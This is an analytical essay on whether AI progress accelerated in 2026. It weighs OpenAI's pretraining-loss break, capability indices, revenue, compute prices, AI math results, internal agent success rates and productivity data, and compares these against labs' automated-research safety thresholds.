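Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, from 2026, has a similar loss to GPT-4.5, so the first part of the 2026 fall only brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached with a bigger model. A chart of only record-low losses would have a steeper trend before the break, and the break would be later and smaller.

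METR left the unreleased model out of its fit. OpenAI's chart dates models by release or evaluation, and a company can evaluate a model long before releasing it. Including the unreleased model would therefore have made the recent slope look steeper than it would on a chart that used only release dates.

Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of slope. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in about five months at the new rate and in more than three years at the old one. The capabilities of a model at 0.69 are harder to predict. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

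### A steady trend should flatten

The speed-up is surprising because loss normally has diminishing returns. In a standard scaling law, it depends on training computation *C* as follows:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

*A* and *α* are constants that a developer estimates from experiments. *E* is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. For example, a programmer might have called a variable "total" or "sum", and no model could reliably predict which from the earlier code. The rest, *L* − *E*, is the reducible loss.

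If computation grows by a factor *g* every year, the reducible loss shrinks by a factor of g^α every year. Each year's fall is a constant fraction of the remaining reducible loss, so the falls get smaller over time. In an invented example with an irreducible loss of 0.50, a reducible loss of 0.40, an *α* of 0.15 and computation that grows 4.4-fold a year, the reducible loss shrinks by 20% a year.

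| Year | Reducible loss at the start | Fall during the year | Total loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.080 | 0.820 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.064 | 0.756 |
| 3 | 0.256 | 0.051 | 0.705 |
| 4 | 0.205 | 0.041 | 0.664 |

To lower the loss by another 0.080 in the second year, the developer would have to increase computation 6.8-fold, compared with 4.4-fold in the first. Effective compute therefore has to grow faster each year even to keep the loss falling at a steady rate, and OpenAI's loss fell at an increasing rate.

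The same formula gives a rough idea of how fast effective compute had to grow before and after the break. If OpenAI's loss was 0.88 at the break, with the same *E* and *α*, a fall of 0.022 a year requires effective compute to grow only 1.5-fold a year, while a fall of 0.156 requires 34-fold growth. In the earlier illustration of a developer whose software improves sixfold, effective compute grew about 17-fold a year. The sixfold estimate covers more than pretraining, but on these numbers the years of very slow growth are harder to explain than the burst that followed.

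However, the result depends heavily on *α*. Halving *α* to 0.075 squares both growth factors, which become 2.2 and about 1,150. No plausible increase in spending could produce 1,150-fold growth in a year, so OpenAI would need an extraordinary advance in software or a large backlog of unused improvements. Outsiders can't tell which value of *α* is closer to the truth without OpenAI's own scaling curve.

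### More computation, better methods or more code

Raschka would like the losses plotted against training computation instead of dates, which would separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods or data. OpenAI could make the comparison precise by applying Davidson's procedure to its 2025 methods.

OpenAI could use more compute for pretraining without using more in total. Raschka notes that most of the attention in 2025 and 2026 went to reinforcement learning. If OpenAI then moved compute back to pretraining, its pretraining loss would fall faster even if its budget grew and its methods improved at the usual pace. A breakdown of each model's compute by training stage would reveal such a shift.

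Changes in the training data are harder to rule out. Because their own models had learned from different datasets, Patel and Han compared them on ten simple benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed text, even though this made the results noisier. A model tends to have a lower loss on text that resembles its training data, even if it is no better in general.

OpenAI's test text is code, so its loss would fall if the company put more code into its training data. Raschka mentions the share of code as one of the unglamorous decisions that still improve pretraining. The improvement in predicting code would be real and commercially valuable, but it might not extend to other text. OpenAI could check by testing the same 13 models on novels, scientific papers and other organisations' code. A general advance in pretraining should bend the loss curves for all of these in early 2026, while adding more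 code to the training data would mainly bend the curves for code.

### Two years of research in a few months

The commenter gw thinks well-known events at OpenAI can explain most of the bend. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. During that time its researchers kept finding improvements and its computing power kept growing, but neither had much effect on the base models it released. OpenAI fixed the problem in about March 2026 with a model code-named Spud, which Greg Brockman, the company's president, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

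Further gains could then follow quickly. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2, and that the largest training runs usually take three or four months. That leaves time for a few overlapping runs, each larger than the last, on computing power OpenAI already had. gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out, but does not insist that it is what happened.

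The long plateau in OpenAI's losses fits this account well. Over the plateau and the fall together, from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by 0.15 in roughly three and a half years, an average of 0.043 a year. With the invented constants above, that requires a 21-fold increase in effective compute, or only about 2.4-fold a year. It is unclear whether OpenAI has returned to its earlier trend or gone beyond it, because the record contains only one step before the plateau, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

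Much of this account rests on Brockman's remark and on what gw calls common knowledge, which weakens it. The timing also fits imperfectly, because loss began to improve with GPT-5.3, slightly before the date gw gives for Spud. However, OpenAI may have used some of the same methods in GPT-5.3 and Spud.

OpenAI could test the explanation by dating each improvement from the small experiment in which it first worked, rather than from the release of a large model that used it. Those dates would be spread fairly evenly over 2024, 2025 and 2026 if researchers had built up a backlog, but concentrated near the end of that period if research had sped up.

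Outsiders will need to see later models to tell whether the faster fall in loss will last. A company can use up a backlog only once, so on gw's account the fall should slow down. A year after the model at 0.76, loss would be about 0.60 at the rate METR measured for 2026, but about 0.72 at the average rate since GPT-4. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it should be easy to see. The unreleased model's lower loss isn't enough to tell, because that model may belong to the same series of larger runs.

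### Could the measurement have created the bend?

According to Mowshowitz, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. Measurement could distort the curve in several ways, which would affect different parts of it.

One is a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. It is not clear whether the published losses are corrected for this. Suppose a piece of code contains 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and GPT-4's total loss on it is 910, an average of 0.91 per token. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well will have an average loss of 0.96 per token.

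A switch of this kind would make newer models look worse than they are, hiding some of the progress after GPT-4. In the example, the hidden progress is 0.048, more than two years of improvement at the old rate. Adding it back would raise the old rate to roughly 0.036 a year and reduce the speed-up from sevenfold to a little over fourfold. But the switch came in 2024, so it could not have caused the fall in 2026. For a tokenizer change to have caused that fall, OpenAI would have had to switch again, to shorter tokens. OpenAI could avoid the problem by dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters in the text, which is the same for every tokenizer.

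OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-out set is small, but random error is probably not the main danger. If the loss on single tokens varies with a standard deviation of 2, 10,000 independent tokens are enough to estimate a model's average loss to within about 0.02, and a million tokens to within 0.002. Tokens from the same file are not independent, so the real errors are larger. But every model is tested on the same text, so a sample that happens to be easy lowers all their losses together. OpenAI could split the sample by project or by file and check that the bend appears in each part.

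Familiarity with the text is a bigger concern when the sample is small. Programmers copy and adapt code, so fragments of the held-out files may also appear in OpenAI's training data. Newer models may know software libraries that did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-4. OpenAI's researchers have also presumably favoured methods that do well on these files, since they are the company's main evaluation set. All three effects would help recent models most. The best check is to run all 13 models on code written after the last of them was trained, and see how much of the bend remains.

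### A gentler bend at Anthropic

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in response to Pachocki, and METR then updated its analysis. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was nearly flat in the earlier years, while Anthropic's kept falling.

The two companies measured loss on different data, so one can compare only the shapes of their curves, meaning whether each company's loss started to fall faster than before, and when. Their loss levels would also be comparable if both companies tested their models on the same text and reported loss per character.

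Anthropic's loss had kept improving, so the company probably had no large backlog of unused research. If the backlog gw proposes were the only reason for OpenAI's break, Anthropic's curve should not bend. Its faint bend suggests that something else, such as larger training runs or better methods, may also have sped up pretraining at both companies. This evidence is weak, because a few good models in 2026 could produce a faint bend by chance.

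Anthropic's two measures are at least consistent with each other, because its capability index has also risen faster since October 2025, but OpenAI's two measures are not.

### Why did capability scores not bend too?

METR thinks loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence, so it expected capability scores to break from trend at about the same time as loss did. It found no such break in the ECI or in its own index, the MCI, which Kinniment and colleagues had just published.

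Epoch AI gives GPT-5 an ECI score of 150.0 in August 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro 155.1 in December and GPT-5.4 Pro 158.6 in March 2026. OpenAI's best score therefore rose at about 15 points a year both in the last months of the plateau in loss and as the loss began to fall. Each score is uncertain by 2 points or more, so the rate for the second period, which covers only three months, is very rough.

The steady rise in capability scores before 2026 is the easier part to explain. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capabilities and o3 scored 149. That gap equals almost a year and a half of progress at 15 points a year, and much of it came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan also reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capabilities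 and barely changed loss, and OpenAI says that a model's written reasoning does not lower its perplexity. A company can therefore make rapid progress for two years while its pretraining loss stays flat.

The lack of a visible speedup in capabilities is harder to explain. One possibility is that capabilities did speed up once loss began to fall, but by too little to notice so far. If lowering the loss by 0.1 adds 5 ECI points, pretraining would have added about 1 point a year before the break and 8 points a year after it. An increase of that size takes about a year and a half to detect, and METR looked only nine months after the break.

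If a fall of 0.1 instead adds 20 points, the same break should have added about 27 points a year, and this would probably be visible in the indices by now. The steady scores imply that the drop in loss added much less than that, unless some other source of progress slowed down at the same time. We would expect this if OpenAI's models had improved mainly at predicting OpenAI's code.

Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed another explanation on 5 December. According to Techkoll, they think a model's benchmark results depend on both how good its base model is and how well it uses additional output tokens, for instance to reason at length or retry after a mistake. OpenAI's models have differed in the balance between the two. The ECI and the MCI let models use output flexibly, so a model with an ordinary base can score well if it uses a long answer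 well.

On this view, OpenAI's progress came mostly from better use of output in 2024 and 2025, and more from better base models in 2026. Overall progress could then continue at the same pace while its source changed. The researchers offered this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. It also requires gains from better use of output to have slowed just as gains from pretraining sped up. That would be less of a coincidence if OpenAI had moved staff or computing power from one to the other.

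Evaluators could test this hypothesis by giving all of OpenAI's models the same short output limit, so that none could make up for a weaker base model by reasoning longer. If the METR researchers are right, scores under that limit should have risen slowly until early 2026 and quickly afterwards. If those scores also lie on a straight line, the fall in loss has not made the models much better at the benchmarks' tasks, with or without long reasoning.

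Pretraining loss and capability scores can disagree without either being wrong. The steady capability scores are good evidence against OpenAI's models as a whole having begun to improve seven times as fast in February 2026, but they are poor evidence against a break in pretraining, which they measure only indirectly. Even if both measures had started improving faster at the same time, that would not have shown that OpenAI's methods had improved, because a much larger training run also lowers loss and raises capability scores.

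The conflict may also be temporary. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model its knowledge and later training as teaching the model to use it. If OpenAI's newest base models could still benefit from more reinforcement learning, some of the gain is still to come, and the company's capability scores should rise above their old trend in 2027.

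## Which signs should appear outside benchmarks?

Another benchmark adds little, because benchmarks share many of their faults. Suppose several are equally noisy and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging five of them gives an error only 8% smaller than that of a single benchmark, and averaging more can never reduce it by more than 11%. Averaging a single benchmark with one equally noisy measure whose errors are unrelated reduces the error by 29%.

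In spring 2026, Todd proposed checking four kinds of evidence for an acceleration: benchmarks, revenue, the productivity of AI researchers, and the price of computing. Researcher productivity is evidence about what is causing an acceleration. Revenue and computing prices depend on what customers will pay, so a developer can't raise them by training on test questions. A wave of mathematical results and OpenAI's records of its own agents at work have since provided two more kinds of evidence.

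### Revenue

Revenue is Todd's favourite measure because it is the hardest to game. If models started to improve faster, the industry's revenue should also grow faster, perhaps after some months while customers try the new models and reorganise their work. But revenue growth can also speed up because developers raise prices or obtain more chips to serve customers who were already waiting.

Combined revenue can even speed up when no company does. The industry's growth factor is an average of the companies' growth factors, weighted by their shares of revenue at the start of the year:

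G = s₁ × g₁ + s₂ × g₂

In the table, one company grows 3.5-fold every year and the other tenfold. The faster company starts with a tenth of the revenue.

| Year | Faster company's share at the start | Combined growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4.2× |
| 2 | 24% | 5.1× |
| 3 | 48% | 6.6× |
| 4 | 72% | 8.2× |

The real growth figures look much like this, rising from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. Todd therefore wanted to see how fast Anthropic would grow once it had most of the revenue. If it kept growing tenfold a year, the whole industry would have sped up. If it slowed to OpenAI's three- or fourfold, the apparent acceleration would have come only from Anthropic's growing share of revenue.

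Revenue has since beaten most forecasts. The two companies' combined revenue reached $100 billion a year by July (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Anthropic's revenue alone was running at about $65 billion a year in September.

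But Anthropic's growth has slowed. In its securities filing of 2 November, it reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, twelve times the figure a year earlier. Revenue grew 47% from the second quarter, down from 144% growth the quarter before. At 47% a quarter, revenue would grow 4.7-fold in a year, closer to OpenAI's old rate than to Anthropic's. One quarter is weak evidence, and a shortage of computing may have held sales back. Todd warned in the spring that there was not enough computing for Anthropic to keep growing at that pace. For now, revenue shows that demand for AI is far stronger than forecasters expected, but not that the industry is on a lastingly steeper trend.

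### The rental price of computing

Todd argues that better algorithms can make chips more expensive to rent, even though each task then needs less chip time. Suppose a task takes an hour on a chip that rents for $2 an hour, and better software cuts this to half an hour. If customers want no more tasks than before, half the chips stand idle and the rent falls. But if customers want three times as many tasks now that each costs $1, they need 1.5 times as many chip-hours. Nobody can build a data centre in a few weeks, so the rent rises until demand matches supply.

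In the long run, a chip's rent depends on the value of the work it can do. Todd put the rent of an Nvidia H100 at about $2 an hour and estimated that one H100 could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. An American office worker costs about $50 an hour. If AI could fully replace such workers, rents could rise a long way before it became cheaper to hire a person. Todd doubts a glut of AI workers would keep rents down, because all the world's chips could run only about 100 million of them at GPT-5's level.

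Chip rents had been falling by about 30% a year, as newer chips did more work for the same money. They then rose by 30% in the four months before Todd's article. The old trend would have lowered them by 11% over that period, so they ended up about 46% above that trend.

Prices can react to better software within weeks, faster than the other signs, but they react just as quickly to other things. Todd thought that two popular new Anthropic products, Claude Code and Cowork, might have caused a temporary rise. A shortage of chips or late deliveries would also raise rents. Comparing rents with the amount of computing in use helps to separate a surge in demand from a shortage of supply, because that amount grows at least as fast as usual in a surge and more slowly in a shortage. The recent hints of slower growth in total computing power fit a shortage slightly better.

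Anthropic's operating loss came mainly from expensive short-term computing contracts, according to its filing, so computing was probably still scarce in the third quarter. But scarcity doesn't show whether algorithms had improved faster than before, because customers would also have bid up the price of renting computing if models had improved at their usual pace and had just become good enough for a large new group of users.

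### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the first historically significant proof from an AI model came in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points on a plane. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once. In November, an Anthropic employee working with Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

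djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. The previous record was four in a year, and the total for 1992 to 2025 was below 32. At the record pace, one would expect two in six months. The rate at which people and machines solve famous problems has clearly broken from its trend.

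AI can start solving open mathematical problems faster even if its ability improves at a steady rate. Mathematicians have already solved most of the problems within their reach, so many of the rest are probably just beyond it. A model solves almost none of these until it approaches that level, and then it solves many in quick succession. In an invented example, the difficulties of 100 open problems follow a bell curve centred on 170 index points, with a standard deviation of 6. A model solves every problem below its ability, which rises by a steady 15 points a year.

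| Ability at the end of the half-year | Problems solved during it |
|---|---|
| 150.5 | 0 |
| 158 | 2 |
| 165.5 | 20 |
| 173 | 46 |
| 180.5 | 27 |

The count explodes and then falls again as the list runs out, although the model improves at the same pace throughout.

Success rates are more informative than counts because they account for the number of problems tried. Quanta Magazine reports that a team led by Google DeepMind evaluated 700 open Erdős conjectures in January 2026 and found new solutions to four. In May, another DeepMind team solved 9 of 353. In October, OpenAI's model fully solved about 234 of roughly 4,000 problems, according to figures in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The success rate rose from 0.6% to 2.5% to 5.9%. The odds of success rose 4.6-fold over the first interval and 2.4-fold over the second, which was slightly longer, so they show no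 acceleration during 2026. This comparison is very rough because the problems came from different lists and OpenAI's were probably harder on average.

These rates also show how much the count depends on effort. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each OpenAI result cost $100 to $1,000. At that cost, a company can attempt thousands of problems that no mathematician would have had time for.

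Counts can also include results that were already known. On Christmas Day in 2025, two enthusiasts announced that an AI had solved Erdős Problem 333. Within hours, someone pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977. The choice of problems can also bias a count. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* warns that people are probably more likely to remember conjectures solved very recently. A ranking by mentions would have the same bias if it included papers written after the solution. But such errors could hardly inflate a count from two solutions to 32.

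Other fields help to decide between faster progress and a threshold. In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR looked for changes of slope around January 2026 in public records of discoveries, with mixed results:

- **Security flaws:** OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026.
- **Mathematics:** METR thought an acceleration likely but hard to measure. It was writing before the October results.
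- **Optimisation:** The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year from better software. Records for training small neural networks quickly showed no clear change of slope either, even though AI had contributed to some of them.

The steepest rises came in fields where AI had only recently become good enough to make discoveries. This favours a threshold over faster AI progress alone, which should also have sped up fields where AI was already contributing. METR finds the lack of progress in optimisation puzzling, though, and offers other explanations. People may have spent far more on using AI to look for security flaws, and AI companies may keep their best algorithms secret.

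The importance of discoveries matters as well as their number. In the first half of 2026, the number of published security flaws grew by 45% compared with the previous six months, but the number that attackers are known to have exploited grew by only 10%. Many of the extra flaws may therefore be minor, although attackers often take months to exploit a new one. This is less of a problem for djbinder's count, which covers only problems that mathematicians often discuss.

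A list sorted by significance would give a better test of pace. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes open problems that mathematicians have placed in several tiers. If AI is accelerating and the steps between tiers are about equally hard, the time between solving one tier and the next should shrink.

### Tasks inside AI companies

Naam compares benchmark trends with the work that AI companies give their own agents. By extrapolation from ECI scores, the best models of September 2026 could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam calculates that this time horizon is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would make the internal horizons about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively.

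OpenAI gets its data from sessions in which researchers delegate work to coding agents. An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded and estimates how long a person would have needed for the same work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In November, OpenAI published newer figures that count only successes without human intervention, which are reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

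We can check Naam's comparison by fitting METR's success curve to these figures. The last two rows of the table show this fit, with the two groups of tasks treated as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

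The implied 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes behind Naam's ratio, so the gap between benchmarks and real work appears genuine. But whether real-world horizons are growing slowly, as Naam claims, depends on the required success rate. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold. The 50% horizon therefore doubled every five months, which is within the range of METR's estimates for its own tasks. Only October's 50% horizon falls within the task lengths that OpenAI measured. The other three horizons are extrapolated to shorter tasks, and the extrapolation is greatest for the 80% horizons.

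An 80% horizon is also a harsh measure of everyday work. If 15% of delegated tasks fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as the researcher changing the plan or asking for something impossible, the agent must complete 94% of the rest to succeed 80% of the time overall. With a curve as shallow as October's, this cuts the horizon to about an eighth. Benchmark designers remove impossible tasks, so this doesn't shorten benchmark horizons.

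The trend in these success rates is uncertain too, because OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time when writing code to run finished models. Shifting a fifth of all tasks from writing that code to monitoring would raise the average success rate by 11 points, even if the models had not improved. Researchers may also have delegated harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

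If AI progress sped up, success on real tasks should rise faster within a few months, as researchers learn what the new models can do. OpenAI's comparison of March with October can't show this, because measuring a change in the rate of improvement requires results from at least three dates.

### World output and productivity

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test of how suddenly AI transforms the economy. The test is whether world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The world economy grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year. If growth rises gradually, it will spend several years near that rate before reaching the 100% needed to double output in one year. If AI causes a sudden jump, output may double in a single year without a four-year doubling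 first.

Christiano's test distinguishes two kinds of future, but it gives little warning, because growth of 19% a year would already be unmistakable. Nordhaus, who compiled the long record of computing costs, later proposed tests that could detect an economic singularity, meaning growth that accelerates without limit, earlier. The tests depend on how easily computers can replace other inputs. If computers replace them easily, cheaper computing keeps raising growth. If not, whatever computers can't do still limits the economy, and computing's share of spending shrinks as it gets cheaper.

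Nordhaus would expect three changes before a singularity. Productivity growth would speed up, information technology would make up more of the economy's capital, and a growing share of income would go to the owners of capital instead of workers. Most of his tests were negative, but his data predate the current AI boom. Some of these signs also have other causes. For example, capital's share of income rises when companies face less competition and charge higher prices.

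American productivity doesn't yet show a break. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That lies between the 1.5% annual growth of the decades before 1995 and the 3% of the decade that followed.

Small changes in productivity growth take a very long time to confirm, as the 1990s showed. With quarterly figures as noisy as they were then, a rise of half a percentage point takes 64 years to reach two standard errors, while a rise of 5 points takes less than a year. An enormous acceleration would therefore show up quickly in productivity data, but only once AI had become important enough to the economy to cause one.

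AI is still a small part of the economy. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of $100 billion equals about 0.3% of US output. If it grew fourfold every year, it would take two and a half years to reach a tenth of US output. Revenue is an imperfect guide to AI's effect, since customers may gain more than they pay, or may just move money from other suppliers. Building data centres can also raise output before AI makes anyone more productive.

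Useful AI may also take years to change how organisations work. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to take over any work that people can specify as a task. People would remain a bottleneck because they would still do the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks. He points to software companies where AI writes nearly all the code but products are released only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much their users have gained. Mathematical discoveries may take even longer to have practical effects. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, though he expected some of their ideas to prove useful eventually.

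Todd notes that AI has had no large effect on output or employment so far, as he and most other forecasters expected. This is very weak evidence against an acceleration in AI, because even if the pace of progress had doubled in late 2025, national statistics would probably not show it yet.

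## How could one tell that AI itself is causing a speed-up?

If AI can do AI research, better models speed up the work that produces the next models. OpenAI says in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* that it wants to build an automated AI researcher while keeping people involved in this process.

AI can speed up AI research without making progress accelerate. Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each new generation lets researchers work 1.5 times as fast. If each generation also takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, because researchers have used up the easier ideas, new generations will keep arriving every 12 months. If each takes only 1.2 times as much work, the intervals shrink to 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. If each takes 1.8 times as much, they grow to 14.4, 17.3 and 20.7 months. AI could therefore be doing most of the research while progress stays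 on trend or slows down, and a trend chart can't show how slow progress would have been without AI.

### Ruling out other causes

A company may also speed up because it hired more people or bought more chips. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. But computation for experiments matters too, and it can grow even if the largest training runs do not. Hiring alone is unlikely to cause a very large change. If research output rises with the square root of the number of researchers, a company has to quadruple its staff, on top of its usual growth, to double its output.

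The timing of a speed-up is also evidence of its cause. If AI is responsible, research should speed up some weeks after staff start using a stronger model, and finished models should improve some months after that. Companies change many things at once, so one such sequence proves little. A speed-up in research after every internal launch would be much harder to attribute to other changes. Results from small experiments suit this test better than release dates because they arrive all the time.

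A randomised trial would be better still. For a month, a company could give half its teams the newest internal model and the other half the previous one, then compare how much each half improved training efficiency. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, says METR could not run a trial comparing work with and without AI because developers preferred to work with it. Staff might accept an older model more readily than none, but the trial would measure only the difference between the two models.

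Developers with stronger internal models should also speed up more, but the expected difference is small. If AI's boost to researchers quadruples every year, a rival three months behind still has about 70% of the leader's boost. That gap would be hard to see in noisy capability scores.

### Why a second increase would be better evidence

If the pace of AI progress doubles once and then holds steady, the doubling could have many causes, such as a new training method that keeps producing gains. It could also come from a feedback loop in which AI's growing help with research only just offsets the increasing difficulty of the problems. A second increase is harder to explain without a strengthening feedback loop, because another unrelated cause would have to occur soon after the first.

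At Anthropic, another year at 29 points would fit both explanations. A year at 44 points would favour a growing loop, although a large one-off advance could also produce that. Detecting an increase of 15 points a year takes nine months to a year of quarterly releases, so one that began in January 2027 would probably not be clear until that autumn.

### A loop through chips

AI could also help to design chips or run chip factories, but that feedback loop would be much slower. A better training method can go into a new training run within months, whereas Nvidia's chip generations have arrived about two years apart. A software loop with a four-month cycle would run six times in the two years a chip loop takes to run once. If each cycle raised the pace of progress by 10%, the software loop would raise it by 77% over those two years. A loop through manufacturing would be even slower, because new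 processes need new machines.

The earliest sign of a chip loop would be a shorter time between starting a chip design and sending it to the factory. AI can also write better software for chips that companies already own. Such software takes effect within weeks, so it belongs to the fast loop even though it makes the hardware look better.

A chip loop makes computation grow faster. An analyst who credits AI only with progress that computation cannot explain would therefore miss it.

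### What the companies' thresholds require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its version of 8 July, has a threshold for automated research that the company can reach in two ways. Its models might become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or AI progress might undergo a "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

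- Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall capabilities. The comparison is both with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest rate it has sustained, over at least three model generations, without significant help from AI.
- It is "plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable to the automation of research" or engineering, and not to more staff or computation, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

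The baseline is stricter than METR's, which was Anthropic's average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If AECI scores had once risen by 18 points a year over three generations, the threshold would be 36 points a year, and the recent pace of 29 would fall short. But Anthropic doesn't have to wait for the data if it already expects a doubling. In its November securities filing, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has.

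In July Anthropic also settled that steady or slowing progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI, because the trend might continue. The threshold is therefore a test for a growing feedback loop, not for a large contribution from AI.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level if its effect equals giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024. The Critical level is fully automated AI research, indicated either by a superhuman research agent or by a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. On an index that rose 15 points a year in 2024, the Critical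 pace would be 75 points a year, while a doubled pace would be 30.

The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the red line is too permissive and that nobody can measure it, since OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement or "several months". The post proposes a halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months. That would be a clearer rule, but METR already struggles to measure horizons of a day with its tests, and a time horizon does not show what caused the progress.

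Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the framework in *Path to Astra* to classify a model's cybersecurity skills.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates, and another for AI that can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at about the same cost.

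### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra estimates how much more in three steps.

Cotra starts with how much of the progress comes from software and how much from computation. Anthropic's policy gives an example in which computation and software efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that pace on a log scale means 81-fold growth a year. If computation still grows threefold, software has to grow 27-fold, which is three times its old pace on the same scale. If software had supplied two thirds of progress instead of half, 2.5 times its old pace would be enough. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times. This step assumes that capability scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute.

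The next step is from software progress to labour. Researchers need computation to test their ideas, so Cotra uses a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas:

research effort = labour^a × experiment computation^(1 − a)

She assumes that software progress is proportional to research effort and that labour and computation matter equally, so *a* is 0.5. If computation is unchanged, labour has to rise by the square of the increase in research effort, which gives 4 to 9 times.

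The table shows the labour required if *a* is different. Ryan Greenblatt has suggested 0.55, according to Kwa.

| Weight of labour (*a*) | Software progress 2× as fast | 2.5× | 3× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7× | 3.7× | 4.8× |
| 0.55 | 3.5× | 5.3× | 7.4× |
| 0.5 | 4× | 6.3× | 9× |
| 0.3 | 10× | 21× | 39× |
| 0.2 | 32× | 98× | 243× |

These multiples refer to researcher uplift as Redwood Research defines it. A fourfold uplift means that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast, which would achieve more than hiring four times as many people.

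If labour matters much less than Cotra assumes, the required uplift becomes implausibly large. Even in the informal Anthropic polls, staff estimated an uplift of about twelvefold, far below 39. It would then be more reasonable to conclude that AI caused only part of the speed-up. Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it cannot be evidence for that assumption.

Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and computation roughly offset this difficulty. At twice the pace, researchers use up the easy ideas twice as fast, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold the new pace. If research effort used to double every year to keep software progress steady, it has to quadruple every year at twice the pace, and AI must supply the extra doubling. With *a* at 0.5, an initial uplift of 4 must reach 8 after six months and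 16 after a year. Cotra's estimate for the present is about 10, with wide uncertainty.

The required uplift is lower if AI is not the only cause of the speed-up. METR credits AI with about 80% of the extra speed. If software and computation contribute equally to progress, AI then has to make software progress 2.1 times as fast, which takes an uplift of 4.6 before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. If overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, the low end of METR's range, an uplift of 2 is enough.

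### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as from 2021 to 2024. Kwa used this figure to estimate researcher uplift. If coding took half of researchers' time and AI helped with nothing else, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

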